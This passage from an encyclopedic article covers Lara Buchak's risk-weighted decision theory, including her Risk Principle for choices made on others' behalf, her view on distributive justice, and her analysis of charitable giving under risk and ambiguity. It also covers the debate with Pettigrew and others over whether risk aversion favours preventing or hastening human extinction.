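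An obvious objection is that a past commitment is not evidence. At a credence of 45%, the committed person in the example believes something they consider more likely false than true. Someone with the same evidence but no past commitment should be agnostic. People's first commitments also depend heavily on where they grew up, so the theory could protect many beliefs they hold largely by accident. Buchak agrees with her opponents that credences should follow the evidence at every moment, but she denies that beliefs must always follow those credences, because she thinks some of a belief's value comes from holding it over time.

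Buchak's argument seems stronger for actions than for beliefs. A graduate student who fails an exam may have good reason to continue the degree, but can do so while admitting that they don't know whether they will finish. She replies that people find it much easier to keep acting on something they believe, especially when they are tempted to stop. She also thinks some relationships are better when trust doesn't waver, provided the other person deserves it.

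Buchak presented her theory in a public lecture at Harvard. The Harvard Salient's *Uncertain Faith Comes to Harvard* suggested that the theory could explain why "conservative deference to tradition" is rational. The theory could equally defend a progressive who sticks to their principles, and Buchak's own examples include committed Democrats and supporters of abortion rights.

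## From personal risk to charity and the long-term future

Buchak's theory lets people decide how cautious to be with their own lives, but it doesn't settle how cautious they should be when a choice affects others. She took up that question in a 2017 article on distributive justice. Over the next six years, she applied her answer to climate policy, charity and threats to human survival.

### Choosing for other people

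In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), Buchak imagines an acquaintance whose sore shoulder is equally likely to be caused by a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly ease a pulled muscle. Either choice is reasonable for oneself, but Buchak thinks one should give the acquaintance ice unless one knows that he would take the risk.

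She generalises this into what she calls the Risk Principle. When choosing for someone else, people should follow that person's attitude to risk if they know it. If they don't, they should assume the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable. The attitude has to be reasonable because someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident may be consistent but isn't a sensible model for anyone else's choices.

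A person buying ice cream for a friend can guess which flavor the friend would like, and it helps to know that most people prefer chocolate. But knowing that most people would accept a gamble doesn't justify taking it for someone who may be in the cautious minority. Buchak explains the difference by asking how one could answer a complaint. "Heat might have left you in agony" is a good reply to someone whose ice did nothing, but "it might have brought relief" is a poor reply to someone whom the heat left in agony.

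Buchak moves from one acquaintance to a whole society by using a thought experiment made famous by the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls. People choose between social arrangements from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which position in society they will occupy. Harsanyi thought they would maximise expected utility, so a society should aim for the highest average utility. Rawls thought they would judge each arrangement only by its worst position. Buchak assumes they have the cautious attitude that her Risk Principle requires, and her conclusion falls between Harsanyi's and Rawls's.

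In her example, one policy leaves 20% of people with a utility of 1, 50% with 4, 29% with 6 and 1% with 7, while another gives everybody 4. The unequal policy has an average of 4.01, so Harsanyi's rule narrowly favours it. With the risk function *r*(*p*) = *p*², Buchak's rule values it at only about 3.10 and favours the equal policy. If the equal policy gave everybody 3 instead, Buchak's rule would favour the unequal policy, while Rawls's would still favour the equal one. She calls her view relative prioritarianism: everyone's interests count, but those of people who are worse off than others count for more. She does not hold that inequality is bad in itself.

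Rawls objected that utilitarians treat a society as if it were one person. Someone who gambles with their own future bears any loss themselves, but a policy can make one person lose so that another gains. Buchak answers that people may take bigger risks than the default with their own lives, but nobody may trade losses against gains in that way between different people. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, points out that her defence depends on Harsanyi's assumption that people behind the veil should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Buchak adopts that assumption without arguing for it.

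Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, raises a different problem, which appears when a policy's results are uncertain. His examples involve two people, Cat and Dan, and two equally likely states of the world. Someone behind the veil knows neither which state is real nor which person they are, so they face four equally likely fates. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², three of his policies compare as follows:

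| Policy | State 1 (Cat, Dan) | State 2 (Cat, Dan) | Value behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 30 |
| Y | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 30 |
| Z | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31 |

The person behind the veil picks Z. Yet Cat and Dan both prefer Y, which has an REU of 32 for each of them, compared with 31 for Z. X also produces a better distribution than Z in both states, by Buchak's own weighting of the worse off. The veil reduces the four outcomes to a list that omits who gets which outcome in which state.

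This damages Buchak's argument for giving more weight to the worse off, though Nebel doesn't think it refutes that idea or her theory of risk. Buchak wants choices that people can justify to everyone affected, and nobody could justify Z to Cat or Dan when Y was available. A defender could reply that her article considers only policies whose results are certain, but she turned next to climate policy and charity, where results rarely are.

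### The Oxford lectures

Oxford University set up the Global Priorities Institute in 2018 to study how to do the most good with limited resources. On 8 February 2019, Buchak gave a seminar there titled *Why we should guarantee a not-so-bad world for future generations*. She argued that policies affecting future people should give much more weight to worse consequences than to better ones, because policymakers ought to assume that those people are very risk-averse. She applied this argument to climate policy, among other issues.

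On 23 May she returned to give the institute's first lecture in memory of the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. Her title was a question about whether effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of helping others, should focus on global health or existential threats. According to the notice for the Global Priorities Institute's *Parfit Memorial Lecture* (2019), health programmes will very probably do a fairly small amount of good, while efforts to prevent a catastrophe often have a low chance of making any difference but could make an enormous one.

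Buchak never met Parfit, but she said that his questions about what people should do, and what their lives should be about, "really animate me as well", according to the transcript from the Global Priorities Institute (2019). She developed the lecture into *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, which the institute released as a working paper in 2022 and the journal *Utilitas* published in 2023.

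### Health, insurance and lottery tickets

The article compares three kinds of programme:

- A steady increase programme does a small amount of good almost for certain. Buchak's examples are a charity that gives out mosquito nets and one that gives cash to people in need.
- Existential insurance lowers the small chance of something terrible. Campaigns against nuclear weapons and precautions against pandemics are of this kind.
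- An existential lottery ticket raises the small chance of something wonderful, such as settling Mars or extending human lives indefinitely.

Buchak supposes that the three options have equal expected utility and asks which one a cautious donor should prefer. In her example, a terrible event has a utility of −100, an ordinary future 0 and a wonderful event 100. The insurance lowers the probability of the terrible event by one percentage point, the lottery ticket raises the probability of the wonderful event by the same amount, and the steady programme makes an ordinary future slightly better. To illustrate the result with numbers, suppose that the terrible and wonderful events each start with a probability of 2% and that *r*(*p*) = *p*². These two assumptions are not Buchak's.

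| Programme | Gain in expected utility | Gain in REU |
|---|---|---|
| Existential insurance | 1 | 1.97 |
| Steady increase | 1 | 1.00 |
| Existential lottery ticket | 1 | 0.05 |

The insurance improves one of the worst possibilities, which a risk-avoidant donor weights at nearly twice its probability. The lottery ticket improves one of the best, which the same donor weights at about a twentieth of its probability. This donor therefore ranks the insurance first and the lottery ticket last, and a risk-seeking donor would reverse the order. The steady programme comes second either way, so a dislike of risk gives donors no reason to favour the charity that is sure to make a difference, a result Buchak calls surprising.

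Ambiguity, meaning uncertainty in which a person can't settle on one precise probability, can make the steady programme rank first. Nobody knows exactly how much a donation reduces the chance of nuclear war. If the reduction could be anything from zero to two percentage points, the insurance adds between 0 and 2 units of expected utility. In the model Buchak uses, a donor takes a weighted average of the most pessimistic and most optimistic figures, and an ambiguity-averse donor gives more weight to the pessimistic one. If that figure gets three-quarters of the weight, the insurance is worth 0.5, as is an equally ambiguous lottery ticket, while the steady programme is still worth 1.

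Many people dislike both risk and ambiguity, and the two attitudes have opposite effects on how much they value insurance. With the illustrative figures above, a donor who has both would value the insurance at 0.99 and the steady programme at 1.00, so a small change in either attitude could reverse the ranking. Both attitudes lower the value of the lottery ticket relative to the steady programme.

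Buchak shows which way donors' attitudes to risk should push them, but she does not conclude that they should move their money from mosquito nets to nuclear disarmament. Real programmes seldom do equal good on average, and if one does far more than another, a donor's caution may not change the ranking. The claim that extinction would be vastly worse than a world that still contains poverty and early death also depends on a theory of how to add up good and bad across many lives.

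### Whose caution should count

In the lecture, Buchak also argued that donors, like anyone making moral decisions, should be as risk-avoidant as is reasonable but neutral about ambiguity. Future people, of whom there may be a great many, can't say which risks they would accept, so under the Risk Principle they get the cautious default. She found no matching default for ambiguity. She suggested that an attitude to ambiguity concerns how beliefs relate to evidence, whereas an attitude to risk concerns how to pursue one's aims. If the averages are equal, her view ranks insurance first, health second and the lottery ticket last. She called the argument tentative and invited objections.

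The article leaves open whether donors should use their own attitudes to risk and ambiguity, those of the people they hope to help, or some objectively correct ones. Donors must also decide whether each is trying to do the most good with their own money or all are trying to do the most good together. Buchak thinks that many of the answers lead to risk-avoidance, ambiguity aversion or both, but she no longer commits to any one of them.

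The same attitudes affect whether donors should spread their money around. Suppose a donor has $200 to give to two charities, and each $100 does 2 units of good if the charity succeeds and 1 if it fails. A donor who maximises expected utility has no reason to split the money if the charities are equally promising, and should give everything to the better one if they aren't. A risk-avoidant donor should split the money between equally promising charities, as long as they don't succeed or fail together. With even odds and *r*(*p*) = *p*², giving everything to one charity is worth 2.5. Splitting the money is worth about 2.63 if the charities' chances are independent, and 3 if one succeeds exactly when the other fails.

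There are exceptions. If everyone else already supports one charity, a cautious donor should give the whole $200 to the other, to hedge the donations as a group. If one charity protects people against a danger that already exists, it may deserve all the money. Buchak suggests that her account may explain why people divide even small donations, though she says she found no source confirming that they do.

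James Snowden had applied her theory to charity four years before the lecture. Snowden (2015) asks whether disliking risk gives a pure altruist good reason to support several charities, and answers no, at least for a single donation. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, accepts that choosing for others differs from choosing for oneself but draws the opposite conclusion from Buchak's, that people choosing for others should reject risk aversion and maximise expected welfare. He allows that there can be other reasons to support several charities, but thinks the best ones apply to large grant-makers rather than typical donors.

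In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Michael Zhao defends risk neutrality in another way, arguing that each moral decision belongs to a larger series and that all but the most risk-averse people would want the whole series to follow expected value. The argument resembles Thoma's objection about everyday gambles, and it works well for donations to many separate health projects, where good and bad luck tend to even out. It is less convincing for extinction, because a single catastrophe would leave no later decisions to make up for it.

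### An argument for extinction

Longtermists hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, begins with a simple version of their case. A donation for mosquito nets might add 630 years of human life on average. A donation that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million billion would add about 9,000, because humanity could survive for another billion years. Pettigrew defended expected utility theory against Buchak in 2015, but he now rejects it and uses her theory to argue for the opposite conclusion to the longtermists'.

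Pettigrew argues that a long future could also be a miserable one, perhaps with most people enslaved by a small ruling group. Work that makes a long happy future more likely also makes a long miserable one more likely, though by less. For instance, virologists who engineer dangerous viruses to prepare for them might help someone who wants to use one as a threat. He compares doing nothing with supporting either a fund for a happy future or a foundation that works towards a painless end to humanity.

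Illustrative numbers, which are not Pettigrew's own, show how the reversal works. Let a long happy future be worth 100, a middling one 20, early extinction 0 and a long miserable future −100. The probabilities below follow his assumptions about how each donation shifts them, and *r*(*p*) = *p*² again:

| Choice | Happy | Middling | Extinction | Miserable | Expected utility | REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
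| Do nothing | 10% | 40% | 49% | 1% | 17.00 | 3.81 |
| Happy future fund | 10.3% | 40.2% | 48.4% | 1.1% | 17.24 | 3.76 |
| Quiet end foundation | 9.8% | 39.8% | 49.6% | 0.8% | 16.96 | 4.10 |

Expected utility favours the happy future fund, and REU favours the quiet end. Pettigrew adds that morality requires a cautious rule, because people should choose according to the combined risk attitudes of everyone affected, with extra weight for the more cautious. He later published the argument in *The Monist* as *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?*

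Buchak and Pettigrew reach such different conclusions mainly because they rank extinction differently. In Buchak's example the catastrophe is the worst thing that can happen, so preventing it is insurance, whereas in Pettigrew's, extinction protects against something worse. Which of them is right depends on how bad the future could become and how likely that is, so a risk-avoidant rule alone can't settle the question.

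Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, dispute every step of the argument. They see little reason to adopt other people's risk attitudes unless one is acting as their legal proxy or elected representative. Pettigrew had argued that a lead hiker should turn back in bad weather because some of the group may be cautious. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without consent explains this better. It also explains why it seems fine to give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, even if the friend might be risk-averse. Their explanation fits Buchak's sore shoulder case just as well, which weakens her main example.

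They also point out that people's choices affect who will exist. Suppose a couple could have a child now who would be either very happy or very unhappy and would grow up cautious, or wait and have a different child who would certainly be fairly content but would grow up to love risk. Whichever child they have, that child's attitude to risk implies that they should have had the other. Buchak can avoid much of this problem when nobody knows what future people will be like, since her default stays the same whoever is born.

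In their most damaging reply to Pettigrew, they accept his caution. People who fear a long miserable future could work directly against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever their attitude to risk, it is better to shift a given amount of probability from that future to a happy one than to extinction. Trying to end humanity could also backfire. Not everyone would agree to stop having children, so the attempt would probably require violence, and survivors might face the misery it was meant to prevent. Pettigrew's argument still shows that a cautious person can't assume a longer future is safer, but it gives them little reason to work for extinction.

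### Risk, inequality and belief

In November 2023 Buchak gave an online talk for Texas A&M University, *How to Care about Risk, Inequality, and Caution*, which connected her work on gambles and social justice with her interest in belief. She described risk aversion, inequality aversion and caution in forming beliefs as three kinds of "aversion to spread".

Theorists usually explain all three as they explain caution about money, by supposing that people care less about each extra unit of something as they get more of it. Many philosophers think, for instance, that a benefit matters less morally when it goes to someone whose life is already good. Buchak's own theories of risk and inequality instead assign weight by rank. In the talk, she argued that an alternative explanation is available in all three areas and can sometimes describe them better. She also set out to distinguish the cases that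 call for it from those where the usual explanation is right.
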